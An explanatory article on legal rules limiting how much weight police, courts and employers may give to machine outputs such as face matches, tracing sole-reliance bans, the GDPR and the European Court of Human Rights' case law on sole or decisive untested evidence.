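# Limiting how much weight a human decision may place on AI output

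## What a limit on evidential weight is

A limit on evidential weight is a rule that lets a decision-maker use a piece of evidence but restricts how much of the decision may rest on it. Legislatures, courts and police departments have written such rules for software that gives people advisory results, such as a face match or a ranking of job applicants. The official, judge or employer who receives the result may consider it, but may not base the decision on it alone or, under stricter rules, mainly on it.

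Suppose a detective runs facial recognition software on a still from a shop's security camera, and it matches the face to a man's booking photograph. Under *Use of Facial Recognition*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's manual, that match is an investigative lead only and may not be the "sole basis for an arrest". The detective then learns that the man lives four miles from the shop and owns a dark jacket like the thief's. The file now contains other evidence, but the match is still nearly the whole reason for suspecting this man rather than any other local owner of a dark jacket. Arresting him now would probably satisfy the rule's wording but not its purpose. Relying this heavily on a match can lead police to arrest the wrong person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on a false match that, according to *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026),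 they had done little to corroborate.

Evidential weight is how far a piece of evidence moves a decision-maker towards a conclusion. A weight limit is a rule, like the Los Angeles one, that limits that weight. A machine output is a score, match, ranking, classification or recommendation that a human decision-maker receives from software.

### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether a court may use an item of evidence at all, and weight is how much the item should count once it is admitted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, a court admits an item only if it bears on a fact that matters to the legal claim and no rule of admissibility excludes it. Such a rule generally excludes hearsay, for example, although people often rely on second-hand reports in everyday life.

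Evidence is weighed after it is admitted, and in a jury trial different people make the two decisions. In Minnesota, the judge rules on admissibility and the jury decides the weight, according to the committee comment on evidence rule 104 that the Minnesota Legislature publishes. Jurors can give admissible testimony zero weight if they think the eyewitness is lying, as Pandya points out in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*.

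Maryland applies both an admissibility rule and a weight limit to the same face match. Under the Maryland Code's *Criminal Procedure § 2-502* (2026), nobody may introduce facial recognition results in a criminal proceeding, except to establish probable cause or a positive identification when a judge is considering a warrant or holding a preliminary hearing. (Probable cause is the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest or a search.) This admissibility rule keeps the match from the trial jury. When the exception applies, the weight limit in the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182* prevents the match from being the sole basis for probable cause or for the identification.

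The judge considering the warrant has a stranger task than jurors who never hear of a match and so cannot overrate it. The judge has seen the match and may find it convincing, but must give it only limited weight. The detective's position is harder still, because nobody filters the output before the detective sees it.

### Fixed values and free evaluation

Most modern legal systems have no general scale of weights for evidence. They let whoever decides the facts judge how much each item is worth, a principle that continental lawyers call the free evaluation of evidence. From the thirteenth century into the nineteenth, however, courts in much of continental Europe followed proof rules that university jurists and church lawyers had assembled from Roman and canon law. Damaška's *Evaluation of Evidence* explains that for crimes that carried death or serious bodily punishment, the judge needed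 "full proof", which meant either two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a confession. Jurists also gave fixed values to lesser kinds of evidence, counting a single witness as half a proof.

The French Revolution broke with this system. Ambos (2023), in *«Intime conviction» in Germany*, dates the official change to an instruction of 1791 that gave the newly created French jury full discretion over the evidence. Prussia followed in 1846, although it kept the old rules for defendants who faced death or life imprisonment. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny had prepared the Prussian reform with a memorandum that contains what is still the best argument against fixing weights in advance. He argued that a person who comes to believe a fact draws on experience, logic and so many circumstances of the individual case that no general rule can capture the process. His argument applies fairly easily to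 machine outputs. A match from a sharp frontal photograph deserves more weight than a match from a blurred ceiling camera, but a rule that covers "results" in general sets the same limit for both.

Damaška separates two effects that a proof rule can have: a positive effect, when it forces a judge to convict someone he believes innocent, and a negative effect, when it forbids him to convict someone he believes guilty. He argues that the old law's full-proof rules had the negative effect but never the positive one, because the judge first had to satisfy himself that the witnesses were unimpeachable or the confession true. He therefore rejects the usual picture of the old law, in which a judge had to convict once two witnesses had sworn, whatever he privately thought.

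Weight limits on machine outputs are negative rules in this sense. They can block a detective from making an arrest but cannot require one. The most serious criticism of the old law, that it made judges condemn people against their own judgement, therefore does not apply to them.

In practice, judges who were sure of a defendant's guilt but lacked the second eyewitness that the negative rules required looked for ways around them, and the law provided several. They could impose a milder "extraordinary" punishment on weaker proof, or neither convict nor clear the defendant and keep the case open in case full proof turned up. A limit that stops decision-makers from acting on a firm conviction creates pressure to act on it in some other way. Ambos also raises an objection of principle, that theories combining the judge's own conviction with a formal minimum of proof never explained how to reconcile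 the two.

Damaška still favours well-chosen negative rules, and he expects them to matter more as science reaches questions that the law now leaves to the judge's unaided mind. He argues that such rules appealed to the medieval Church partly because it needed a way to supervise the decisions of its lower courts. A superior can check a file for two witnesses, but not for a judge's inner conviction.

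### Five forms of weight limit

Modern weight limits come in five forms, some much more demanding than others.

- A ban on sole reliance requires that something else also support the decision. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020), police may not use a face match as the "sole basis to establish probable cause".
- A ban on decisive or main reliance applies even where other evidence exists, if the restricted item is what settles the outcome. The best-known relative of this rule is the European Court of Human Rights' test for convictions that rest solely or decisively on a witness whom the accused could not question.
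- A corroboration requirement specifies what the other support must be like. The Maryland bill demands "additional, independently obtained evidence".
- A ranking rule lets an item count so long as it does not outweigh the other factors. An employer might tell a hiring panel to give a software ranking no more weight than the interview.
- An instruction to discount tells the decision-maker to count an item for less than it appears to be worth. A bank might tell its loan officers to treat a credit score as weaker evidence than it looks. The New Jersey Courts have an all-or-nothing relative of this in their evidence rules: the judge tells jurors to disregard a defendant's statement if they find it not credible.

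A ban on sole reliance is the easiest form of limit to apply and the easiest to satisfy, because applying it takes little more than a list of what is in the file. Washington's legislature allowed police to combine a facial recognition match with other lawfully obtained information and set no minimum for how much that information must add, so a detail as weak as a dark jacket would be enough.

A corroboration requirement takes more work to meet, because someone has to find out where the other evidence came from. Corroboration is other evidence that supports the same conclusion, and it is independent only if the first item did not help to produce it. Suppose the detective puts the matched man's photograph in a line-up and the shop assistant picks him out. The software chose that man because he looks like the person on the camera, so the assistant may well see the same resemblance. Government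 Technology reported that the ACLU of Maryland, a civil rights group, asked the state police to say in their policy that a line-up generated by facial recognition does not count as independent evidence.

Legislators can also make the limit too strict. Read literally, the Maryland bill requires the additional evidence to be either a positive identification or evidence "establishing probable cause." If the other evidence establishes probable cause on its own, the detective does not need the match, and the weight limit is close to a ban on relying on the match.

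Bans on main reliance, ranking rules and instructions to discount all assume that someone can say how much of a decision came from one item and how much from the rest. This is a deeper difficulty, because a file lists the items but not how much each one contributed.

All five differ from a ban on the tool and from a requirement that a human take part. Washington's legislature put all three kinds of rule into one chapter. Police there may not use facial recognition to identify someone from a sketch. For decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, agencies must also ensure "meaningful human review", which the legislature defined as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. A trained reviewer with this authority meets the definition even if they agree with the software every time, only because of its output. Only the ban on sole reliance restricts the grounds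 for the decision.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Legal limits on the weight of machine outputs date back to at least the 1970s. Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of France's data protection law of January 1978, sets separate rules for courts and other decision-makers. A court decision that assesses human behaviour may not be based on any automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality, while an administrative or private decision may not be based *solely* on such processing. The European Union (1995) adopted the weaker version in Article 15 of its data protection directive, which required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" that evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance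 at work. It allowed exceptions for certain contracts and for decisions authorised by a law with safeguards. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and adds explicit consent to the exceptions. France kept the stricter rule for judges when parliament revised its law that year. *Amendement n° CL104*, by the deputy Paula Forteza (2018), restated the split between courts and other decision-makers.

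In the Washington statute, "solely" concerns whether there is any evidence besides the match. In the directive, it came to concern whether a person influences the decision. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, reads Article 15 as covering decisions in which no person actively exercises any real influence on the outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, draws the same line for the GDPR. In his example, a bank employee refuses a loan on a system's recommendation, and Article 22 does not apply as long as the employee is not merely rubber-stamping. On that reading, an employee who thinks carefully about a credit score and then follows it is outside the prohibition even if there is no other evidence, whereas a Washington detective who thinks just as carefully about a match and treats it alone as probable cause has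 broken the law. Courts have since interpreted Article 22, but its plain wording is closer to a requirement of human involvement than to a limit on weight. Article 15 was also little used, and Zuiderveen Borgesius calls it a dead letter.

Its drafters had nevertheless worried about weight. In 1992 the European Commission explained, in a passage Bygrave quotes, that a computer's result has an apparently objective character to which a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight". Psychologists and lawyers now call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine output without enough checking. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, it arises partly because people often lack the time, context or skill to reach their own view of the case, and partly because following the computer can look like a way to reduce their own responsibility. The bias is hard to spot in any single decision, because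 a person who agrees with the machine may have checked its output and found it correct.

Automation bias is a reason to want weight limits, but also a reason to doubt that they work. A detective who already trusts the match may see the jacket as confirming it, and sincerely report that the arrest rested on both.

Whether such limits can be applied therefore depends on three things. The limit must be defined precisely enough that two people with the same file would agree on whether the detective had kept it. People must be able to obey it, which means holding back part of their trust in something they have already seen and believed. Others must be able to check whether they obeyed it. Washington requires agencies to keep records of their facial recognition use that are sufficient for auditing compliance with their own policies. An auditor could learn from a log of searches that the detective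 ran the photograph and got a name, but not whether the detective would have arrested the same man without it.

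## The European rule on sole or decisive untested evidence

Since 1986 the European Court of Human Rights has been working out how much of a criminal conviction may rest on evidence that the accused had no chance to test. The court, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judges usually see a case years after the trial and learn much of what they know about it from the national courts' written judgments. Someone auditing the detective's arrest would be in a similar position, working from a file and the detective's own account.

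### The right to question witnesses

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing. Article 6(3)(d) lets anyone charged with a crime question the witnesses against them, or have them questioned, and call their own witnesses under the same conditions. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the prosecution must normally produce all its evidence in the accused's presence at a public hearing. The accused must also have an adequate opportunity to challenge each witness, either when the witness makes the statement or later. Evidence is untested if the affected person had no such opportunity to question or examine its source.

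The European Court of Human Rights gives the word "witness" a wide meaning. *Absent witnesses and other restrictions on the right to examine witnesses* (2025), a guide by the Court's registry, lists victims, co-accused, experts, people who pick a suspect out of an identity parade and, in some instances, documents. The test is whether the statement may serve "to a material degree" as the basis for a conviction.

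The Court leaves admissibility to national law. It assesses whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, which depends partly on how heavily the conviction rested on the untested statement. The rule therefore limits the weight that statement can carry, and the Court applies it after the trial is over.

### From Unterpertinger to Al-Khawaja

The limit first appeared in *Unterpertinger v. Austria* (1986). The Court held there, as it later recalled in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery*, that a conviction unduly restricts the rights of the defence if it rests solely or mainly on witnesses whom the accused could not question at any stage. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), the conviction rested decisively on anonymous and absent witnesses. The Dutch courts had treated their statements with caution, but the Court thought this could hardly replace observing the witnesses directly.

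In its early cases the Court had also criticised the state for failing to justify a witness's absence or anonymity, so those cases did not settle whether the weight given to untested evidence could by itself make a trial unfair. In Doorson v. the Netherlands (1996), the Court held that a conviction based solely or decisively on a witness would be unfair even if the state had a good reason for not calling that witness. The Court also first discussed counterbalancing in Doorson. It accepted the use of two anonymous witnesses because the defence had still been able to challenge their reliability.

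By Lucà v. Italy (2001), the rule had become a flat ban on decisive reliance on untested evidence. Judge Nicolas Bratza later said that no procedural safeguard in the national system could satisfy this version of the rule. In John Murray v. the United Kingdom (1996), the Court had already set a similar limit on the use of an accused person's silence, holding that a conviction may not rest solely or mainly on a refusal to answer questions.

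In 2009 a chamber of seven judges applied the strict rule to two English trials and found both unfair. The British government asked for a rehearing. In Horncastle, decided before the rehearing took place, the UK Supreme Court declined to follow the rule. In 2011 the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges, ruled that decisive untested evidence would no longer make a trial unfair by itself. Such evidence instead requires "the most searching scrutiny" and enough safeguards to make up for it.

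### Two reasons for the rule

The Grand Chamber relaxed the rule but kept the two reasons for having it. One is accuracy, since a statement against the accused may be "designedly untruthful or simply erroneous", however convincing it looks. The Court quoted the English judge Stephen Sedley, who wrote that it is "seductively easy" to think a case has no answer after hearing only one side. Evidence that looks compelling on paper can look very different after a searching examination.

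The other reason is that the accused must have a real chance to answer the case. The Court held that fairness cannot depend solely on whether the evidence appears reliable if the accused has no means of challenging it. Even if an absent witness's statement later turns out to be entirely true, and the conviction was therefore correct, the accused had no way to challenge the main accusation at trial.

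The Court concluded from these reasons that the more important the evidence, the greater the potential unfairness in letting its source stay away, and the greater the need for safeguards. The UK government had objected that the rule treats all important hearsay as unreliable. The Court replied that the rule is needed because a mistake in important evidence does more damage, not because all such evidence is unreliable.

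### The three steps

The European Court of Human Rights' *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015), a second Grand Chamber judgment, sets out the current test as three questions:

1. Was there a good reason for the witness's absence, and so for admitting the untested statement?
2. Was that statement the sole or decisive basis for the conviction?
3. Were there enough counterbalancing factors to make up for the handicap to the defence, so that the trial as a whole was fair?

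Good reasons for a witness's absence include death, illness and fear. If a witness is abroad or missing, the trial court must have made all reasonable efforts to bring them to court, which normally means searching with police help and asking the other country for assistance. The lack of a good reason does not automatically make a trial unfair, but it counts heavily against the state and may be the deciding factor in finding the trial unfair.

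The Court makes an exception when the accused or their associates frightened the witness. It then treats the accused as having given up the right to question that witness, even when the witness's statement is the only evidence. The threat does not make the statement more likely to be true, so the exception does nothing for accuracy. It makes sense only because the accused forfeited their own chance to answer.

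On the second question, "sole" has caused little trouble. It means the only evidence against the accused. "Decisive" is harder to define. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery*, the Court defined it as evidence of such significance or importance that it "is likely to be determinative of the outcome of the case", and said that national courts should read the word narrowly. It said that evidence is not decisive merely because it has some value as proof, or because a conviction would have been less likely without it. As the English Court of Appeal had pointed out, virtually all evidence would meet that last test.

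The more strongly other evidence corroborates a statement, the less likely the Court is to call it decisive. Under this definition, the detective's face match would be decisive even though it is not the sole evidence, because the address and the jacket add little.

In *Schatschaschwili* the Court added a category below "decisive". If the Court cannot tell whether a statement was decisive but is satisfied that it carried "significant weight" and may have handicapped the defence, it still checks the safeguards. A national court cannot avoid this review simply by describing a statement as important rather than decisive.

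The result is a sliding scale, on which more important untested evidence requires stronger safeguards. The Court has not put numbers on this scale, so a judge can tell that untested evidence from a sole eyewitness requires stronger safeguards than evidence from a minor witness, but not how much stronger.

### The counterbalancing factors

A counterbalancing factor is a safeguard that makes up for the lost chance to test evidence by allowing a fair assessment of its reliability. The Court described six kinds in *Schatschaschwili*:

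- Caution by the trial court. The judges should show that they knew an untested statement carries less weight and explain in detail why they believed it. In a jury trial, the Court looks at what the judge told the jurors about the statement.
- A video recording of the witness's earlier questioning. The court, the prosecution and the defence can then watch how the witness behaved and form their own impressions.
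- Corroborating evidence. This may be forensic evidence, an expert's opinion on injuries or credibility, or testimony from people whom the witness told soon after the event. A very similar account from another victim is especially valuable if the two did not collude and the defence could cross-examine the second one.
- Indirect questions. The defence may be able to put questions to the absent witness during the trial, for instance in writing.
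- Questioning during the investigation. If the authorities already expect the witness to miss the trial, the Court considers it essential to give the defence this chance beforehand.
- A chance for the accused to tell their own side and attack the witness's credibility. This works better if the defence knows who the witness is and can look for a motive to lie.

Only the indirect questions and the questioning during the investigation let the defence get answers from the witness. The other four help the court judge the statement or help the accused challenge it by other means. This difference mattered a good deal when the Court applied the list.

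The Court also considers corroboration twice. Strong supporting evidence makes the Court less likely to find a statement decisive, and if it finds the statement decisive anyway, the same evidence counts as a safeguard. The two uses differ slightly, because evidence can make a witness more believable without being able to prove the crime itself.

### Three cases compared

The Court found the untested evidence decisive in each of the three leading cases, but only one of the convictions survived.

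| | Al-Khawaja | Tahery | Schatschaschwili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Indecent assault on a patient | Wounding with intent | Robbery and extortion |
| Absent witness | The patient, who had died | A bystander, who was afraid | Both victims, who had returned to Latvia |
| Main supporting evidence | A second patient's similar account, tested in court | The wounded man, who had not seen who stabbed him | Phone and GPS data, the accused's partial admission, hearsay and a similar robbery |
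| Main safeguard besides supporting evidence | A warning to the jury, with gaps | A full warning to the jury | A careful written assessment of credibility |
| Outcome | Fair, by 15 votes to 2 | Unfair, unanimously | Unfair, by 9 votes to 8 |

Two patients accused Imad Al-Khawaja, a doctor, of assaulting them while they were under hypnosis. One of them, S.T., died before the trial, and the judge had to decide whether the jury should hear her police statement. He said of the charge concerning her, "no statement, no count one". The Court saw no reason to contradict him and accepted that the statement was decisive.

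The conviction stood mainly because the other patient, V.U., gave evidence in court. Her account strongly resembled S.T.'s, and there was no sign that the two women had colluded. The Court found it hard to imagine stronger corroboration for an assault in a private consultation. It also relied on two friends whom S.T. had told soon after the event. The trial judge had warned the jury that the friends' evidence was not independent, since they knew only what S.T. had told them. Their testimony made it less likely that S.T. invented the story later, but, unlike V.U.'s, it would have repeated any mistake S.T. had made from the start.

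Ali Tahery's trial had no evidence comparable to V.U.'s account. Tahery had fought with a man, S., in a London alley, and S. was stabbed three times in the back without seeing who did it. When police questioned people at the scene, nobody claimed to have seen Tahery stab him. Two days later a witness, T., told the police he had seen Tahery do it. T. was too frightened to testify before the jury, so the prosecution read out his statement. S.'s evidence confirmed some details of the fight but only indirectly supported T.'s account of who had held the knife.

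The government pointed to the judge's warning to the jury and to Tahery's freedom to give his own account, but the Court considered both insufficient. Tahery could deny the stabbing, but he could not ask T. how well he had seen it or why he had waited two days. The judge's warning was full and careful, but the Court held that no warning could make up for an untested statement by the only prosecution eyewitness when it was the only direct evidence.

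The German case was closer. In February 2007 Swiadi Schatschaschwili and an accomplice entered a flat in Göttingen whose occupants, O. and P., worked there as prostitutes. According to the trial court, the accomplice threatened O. with a knife and took her money, while Schatschaschwili chased P. after she jumped from the balcony. Police had been tapping phones in another investigation, and two recorded calls placed him in the flat and described the jump. GPS data showed that a co-accused's car was nearby. Schatschaschwili admitted at trial that he had been there and had followed P.

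The Court still found the women's statements decisive. The women were the only eyewitnesses to the robbery, and the phone and GPS data could show that the defendant was in the flat but were not conclusive about what happened there. The trial court had handled the statements carefully, in a judgment of about 152 pages, and had tried hard to get the women to testify. It had arranged a video hearing in Latvia, but the Latvian judge cancelled it after the women produced medical certificates.

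The state lost mainly because prosecutors had not appointed a lawyer for Schatschaschwili before the trial, when a German investigating judge questioned O. and P. The judge questioned the women shortly before they went home because prosecutors feared losing their evidence. German law would have allowed prosecutors to appoint a lawyer, who could then have attended and asked questions. In the Court's view, by not doing so they took a foreseeable risk that the defence would never be able to question the women.

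Schatschaschwili's case had more technical evidence than Al-Khawaja's, and it also had tested testimony about a similar crime, from the victims of an earlier robbery in Kassel. The outcomes seem to differ partly because the German authorities could have prevented the evidence from going untested, whereas S.T. had died and could not attend. Six of the eight dissenting judges agreed with the majority that O. and P.'s evidence was decisive but disagreed about whether the safeguards were enough, which suggests that, in this case at least, "decisive" was easier to apply than the sliding scale.

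### How the Court finds the weight

The Court does not retry cases, so it starts from what the national courts wrote in their judgments about the importance of the untested evidence. It then compares their assessment with its own definitions of "sole" and "decisive" and considers whether the assessment was unacceptable or arbitrary. If the national courts took no position, or an unclear one, the Court makes its own assessment.

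In Al-Khawaja's case the jury gave no reasons, so the Court used what the trial judge had said when he admitted the statement. In *Schatschaschwili* there were plenty of written reasons, but they did not settle whether the untested evidence was sole or decisive. The trial court had called O. and P. *maßgebliche* witnesses, which in German can mean "key", "important", "significant" or "decisive". The appeal court had referred in general terms to a prosecutor's argument that their evidence was neither sole nor decisive. The Court found neither court's wording clear enough, so it listed the remaining evidence and considered what that evidence could prove.

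This method has the great practical advantage of not requiring the Court to know what anyone was thinking. However, it measures how much the conclusion depended on the statement, which can differ slightly from how much weight the judges gave it. For example, a vivid eyewitness account might have swayed the judges most, even though the forensic evidence would have been enough on its own. The Court could then reasonably find that the eyewitness account was not decisive.

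The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Jaupi v. Albania* (2025) shows how much depends on the other evidence in the case. Kastriot Jaupi was convicted of trying to kill a police chief in an ambush in September 2000 and of killing him that December, in both cases partly on the statements of the same absent witness, R.B. R.B. told police that Jaupi had admitted the ambush to him and had borrowed his car on the morning of the murder. R.B. then went abroad, and the authorities could not find him.

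For the murder, the Court found that R.B.'s statement was not decisive and did not carry significant weight. An off-duty policeman had seen the shooting and identified Jaupi's alleged accomplice as the gunman, another witness had identified Jaupi leaving with a gun, and several people had described a feud. The Court therefore found no violation and did not need to examine the safeguards. For the ambush, the only evidence linking Jaupi to the attack itself was R.B.'s statement and that of another absent man, B.H., who also reported a confession. The other evidence mostly concerned motive, so the two statements were decisive.

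The Albanian courts had shown no particular caution about them and had ignored Jaupi's argument that the two confessions supposedly took place at about the same time, one in Albania and the other in Athens. The Court found the trial unfair on this charge.

The murder part of the judgment is less reassuring than it first looks, because the Strasbourg judges counted one untested statement among the evidence that made another unimportant. The witness who had picked Jaupi out from photographs did not appear at the trial either, and the court had only read his police statement aloud. The Strasbourg judges reviewed only R.B. and B.H., the two witnesses they had asked the Albanian government about. An auditor who checks items one at a time could easily rely on untested evidence in the same way.

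The European Court of Human Rights sometimes sets out the test almost as a form. Its judgment on an application by Vahe Khachatryan, who was convicted of aiding and abetting an aggravated murder, uses a short table with a column for each of the test's three questions: the nature of the absent witness's evidence, the reasons for the absence, and the steps taken to compensate.

### Judgments since 2021

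Several later judgments concern who has to justify testing, and what happens when the accused did get to question the witness.

*Keskin v. the Netherlands* (2021) concerned a man whom a Dutch appeal court had convicted of directing a company's fraud. The appeal court had refused to let his lawyer question seven people whose police statements were in the file, partly because the defence had not indicated which points in the statements were wrong. The European Court of Human Rights held that the defence did not have to do so. If the prosecution relies on a witness and the trial court may use the statement to convict, the court must presume that the defence has an interest in questioning that witness. Defendants who want to call their own witnesses still have to explain why the testimony matters.

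*Keskin* removed a practical difficulty for defendants, who often cannot say what is wrong with a statement before anyone has questioned the person who made it. The judgment also led the Dutch Supreme Court to adopt the presumption in its case law in April 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *Supreme Court amends its case-law to ensure defendants’ rights to cross-examine witnesses*.

The presumption does not guarantee that the defence can ask its questions, or that a conviction will be overturned if it cannot. In *Snijders v. the Netherlands* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation although the defence could not directly cross-examine an anonymous witness. *Engels protiv Belgije* (2025) summarises a Belgian case in which the Court reached the same result although the accused could not question his co-accused before the appeal court about their statements during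 the investigation.

In *Fajstavr v. the Czech Republic* (October 2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered a decisive witness who was suspect but, unlike the witnesses the rule covers, had answered the defence's questions. The witness, known as N.M., had confessed to carrying drugs to Switzerland and named Aleš Fajstavr as an organiser of two of her trips. Prosecutors gave her the status of "cooperating accused", which allowed the Czech court to reduce her sentence. She received three years in prison and he received ten.

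N.M. had an obvious reason to please the prosecution, and her testimony was the key evidence against Fajstavr. The Court nevertheless found no violation. His lawyer had questioned her at length before the trial, and she answered questions again in court. The Czech judges had also considered her possible motives, an expert's report on her mental state and the other evidence. The Court observed that she had first accused Fajstavr before receiving any benefit, and that her fuller account had exposed her to a more serious charge.

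There was little corroboration of N.M.'s evidence against Fajstavr. Phone recordings and bus company records supported what she said about another member of the group, but did much less to connect Fajstavr with the drugs. Her former partner had told police that Fajstavr was once present when she was given drugs to transport, and Fajstavr admitted visiting her flat and going with her to the bus station. Judging by Tahery's case, this support would probably not have been enough if N.M. had been absent. One judge, Georgios Serghides, dissented because he considers it a fundamental flaw for a rewarded accomplice's word to be the decisive evidence for a conviction.

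The European Court of Human Rights has not limited the weight of doubtful evidence in the way it has limited the weight of untested evidence. When a witness has a motive to lie, the Court considers many factors, including whether the defence knew about the witness's deal with the prosecution, whether the national courts recognised the risk of false testimony, and whether untainted evidence supports the testimony. A conviction can still rest decisively on such testimony if the defence could test the witness and the judges treated the evidence with care.

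Czech law has changed in much the same way as the European rule, where the flat ban in Lucà gave way to a review of safeguards. In 2012 the Czech Supreme Court said that a cooperating accused's statement could not be the sole basis for a finding. In 2020 the Constitutional Court allowed findings based solely on such a statement, as long as the court explains sufficiently and logically why it believes the statement.

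Judges may also have to hear a decisive witness in person, even after the defence has questioned the witness. The registry's guide lists *Anna Maria Ciccone v. Italy* (2025), in which an Italian appeal court overturned an acquittal in a case where expert evidence was decisive. The Court found a violation of the defendant's right to have the experts examined again. In September 2026, it applied a similar idea to an eyewitness in a case about two Irishmen and a killing in Rotterdam.

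In *Brunell and McArdle v. the Netherlands* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the appeal judges had relied decisively on a witness whose credibility was seriously in doubt and had not assessed him in person. The witness, known as X, said Brunell and McArdle had stabbed the victim while X was out buying drinks. X was himself a suspect, and he made the accusation only after seeing the investigation file. An investigating judge questioned him with the defendants' lawyers present. The trial court then found X too unreliable and acquitted both men of the killing, but convicted them of disposing of the body. The appeal court believed X without hearing him and sentenced each man to 13 years.

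The appeal court had recognised the need for corroboration. It pointed to DNA from the victim and one defendant on a chainsaw, which linked that defendant more clearly to the disposal of the body than to the stabbing. It also relied on phone-tracking data, which in its view confirmed much of X's account and showed that the defendants' phones had stayed in or near the flat. The trial court had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from phone-tracking data, finding that if anyone had left the flat that evening, it was probably one of the defendants and not X.

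## Objections to the European rule and the replies

The fullest case against the European rule comes from English judges who had to decide whether to follow it. In May 2005 somebody beat Peter Rice in his flat in Birkenhead. Christopher Horncastle and David Blackmore admitted they had gone there to help recover stolen property, but blamed another man for the beating. Rice gave the police a statement, in which he said his memory was vague. He died of an unrelated illness before the trial. The judge let the jury hear the statement, and it was decisive in convicting both men.

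The appellants in *Regina v Horncastle and another* (2009) relied on the Strasbourg chamber judgment that had just found the trials of Al-Khawaja and Tahery unfair. Seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously declined to follow it, as the English Court of Appeal had done earlier the same year. Most of the Supreme Court's objections would apply to a weight limit on any kind of evidence.

### Whether "decisive" is too vague

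Lord Phillips, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, started from the English principle that a court admits only evidence that could help to prove something. In theory, any piece of such evidence might be what finally convinces the jury. If that possibility makes evidence decisive, a ban on decisive hearsay bans all hearsay. He quoted a 1997 dissent in which Judge van Dijk of the Strasbourg court complained that a court only ever uses anonymous testimony because it considers the testimony decisive.

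The chamber gave grounds for this criticism by treating the statement against Tahery as decisive because a conviction would have been less likely without it. The Grand Chamber's narrower definition of 2011 no longer covers every useful piece of evidence. English legislation already used the words "sole or decisive". Since 2008, it has required judges considering a request for anonymity to ask whether the witness's evidence might fit that description in the case against the defendant.

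The Dutch criminal lawyer de Wilde argues in *Het arrest Al-Khawaja & Tahery* (2012) that the new definition does not fit the Court's earlier decisions. In two Dutch cases, Verdam and Scheper, only the victims' statements described the alleged acts, so the accused would have been acquitted without them. The Court had nevertheless held that the statements were not decisive, because other evidence supported them.

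The definition contains two tests: whether the statement is likely to determine the outcome, and how strongly the remaining evidence supports the statement. A statement can be both indispensable and well supported, in which case the tests give different results.

De Wilde also doubts that the Court applied its definition of "decisive" with much care. In Al-Khawaja's case, it found the dead patient's statement decisive because of a single remark by the trial judge. It listed the other evidence only at the next step, when it needed safeguards. He concedes that the Court could hardly have defined the word further, since so much depends on the facts of each case.

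That seems right. The Strasbourg judges applied the word with little trouble in *Schatschaschwili*, but it is harder to apply in a case like *Verdam*. Anyone who uses it to limit the weight given to machine outputs should say which of the two tests they mean.

### Whether anyone can obey the rule

A clear limit can still be impossible to keep. Lord Phillips thought that even a professional judge would find it hard to obey the duty not to treat a statement as decisive. The judge can remind himself of the rule and write in his judgment that he followed it, but an appeal court will often be unable to tell whether he did. Jurors would have to use the statement as support without letting it decide the case, which Lord Phillips thought would take "mental gymnastics that few would be equipped to perform".

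He concluded that in a jury trial the rule could only work as a rule of admissibility, with the judge excluding every statement that might prove decisive. The Court of Appeal had already explained the difficulty, which is that a judge normally rules on admissibility before hearing the evidence. A prosecution witness may then lose credibility under questioning, leaving the hearsay without support, or one defendant may say something that unexpectedly supports it against another. If a verdict can be overturned because the hearsay became decisive during the trial, judge and jury may find themselves "shadow-boxing". A defendant who is thinking of pleading guilty also cannot know which evidence will count.

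The Grand Chamber replied that nobody has to settle the question in advance. By the end of the prosecution case, the trial judge can compare the untested statement with everything else the jury has heard. Appeal judges can make the same comparison, since they already have to decide whether convictions are safe.

Kjølbro (2015), a Strasbourg judge, later set out the timing in more detail in *Case of Schatschaschwili v. Germany, Dissenting Opinion of Judge Kjølbro*. He explained that when the prosecution asks to use an absent witness's statement, the trial court considers the reason for the absence. At the end of the hearing, when the court decides whether to convict, it considers whether the statement is decisive. He agreed with the English judges that it is often difficult, if not impossible, to know how important the statement will be when the prosecution makes its request.

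This reply addresses the timing but not whether people obey the rule. A judge can compare the statement with the other evidence without knowing what the jurors thought of it, but that does not show that people who have heard a convincing statement can confine it to a supporting role. The judge's check is an improvement, but it requires a second person. The detective with the face match has no such person unless a supervisor or prosecutor reviews the file before the arrest.

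### Evidence that is important and reliable

The English judges also thought the rule restricts evidence for the wrong reason. The Court of Appeal imagined a woman who telephones the police, screams that X is there with a knife, and is found stabbed to death when they arrive. Her call might be the sole evidence against X, but it is very hard to believe that she would name X while Y was attacking her. Unimportant hearsay, on the other hand, can be thoroughly unreliable. The court concluded that the importance of evidence and its reliability are entirely separate issues.

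Lord Phillips called the result a paradox, because the more convincing the evidence is, the less a court can rely on it. In his example, a visitor to London sees a driver hit and kill a cyclist and then drive away. The visitor tells the police the car's registration number, make and colour, and that the driver had a beard, and later dies abroad. The police find that the car with that number matches the description and belongs to a bearded man, who refuses to say where he was. Lord Phillips argued that under the strict rule the owner would have to go free.

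The European Court of Human Rights had itself accepted something similar for another kind of evidence. In Khan v. the United Kingdom (2000), the only evidence was a tape recording that the police had obtained unlawfully. The Court held that when evidence is very strong and there is no risk of its being unreliable, it needs correspondingly less support.

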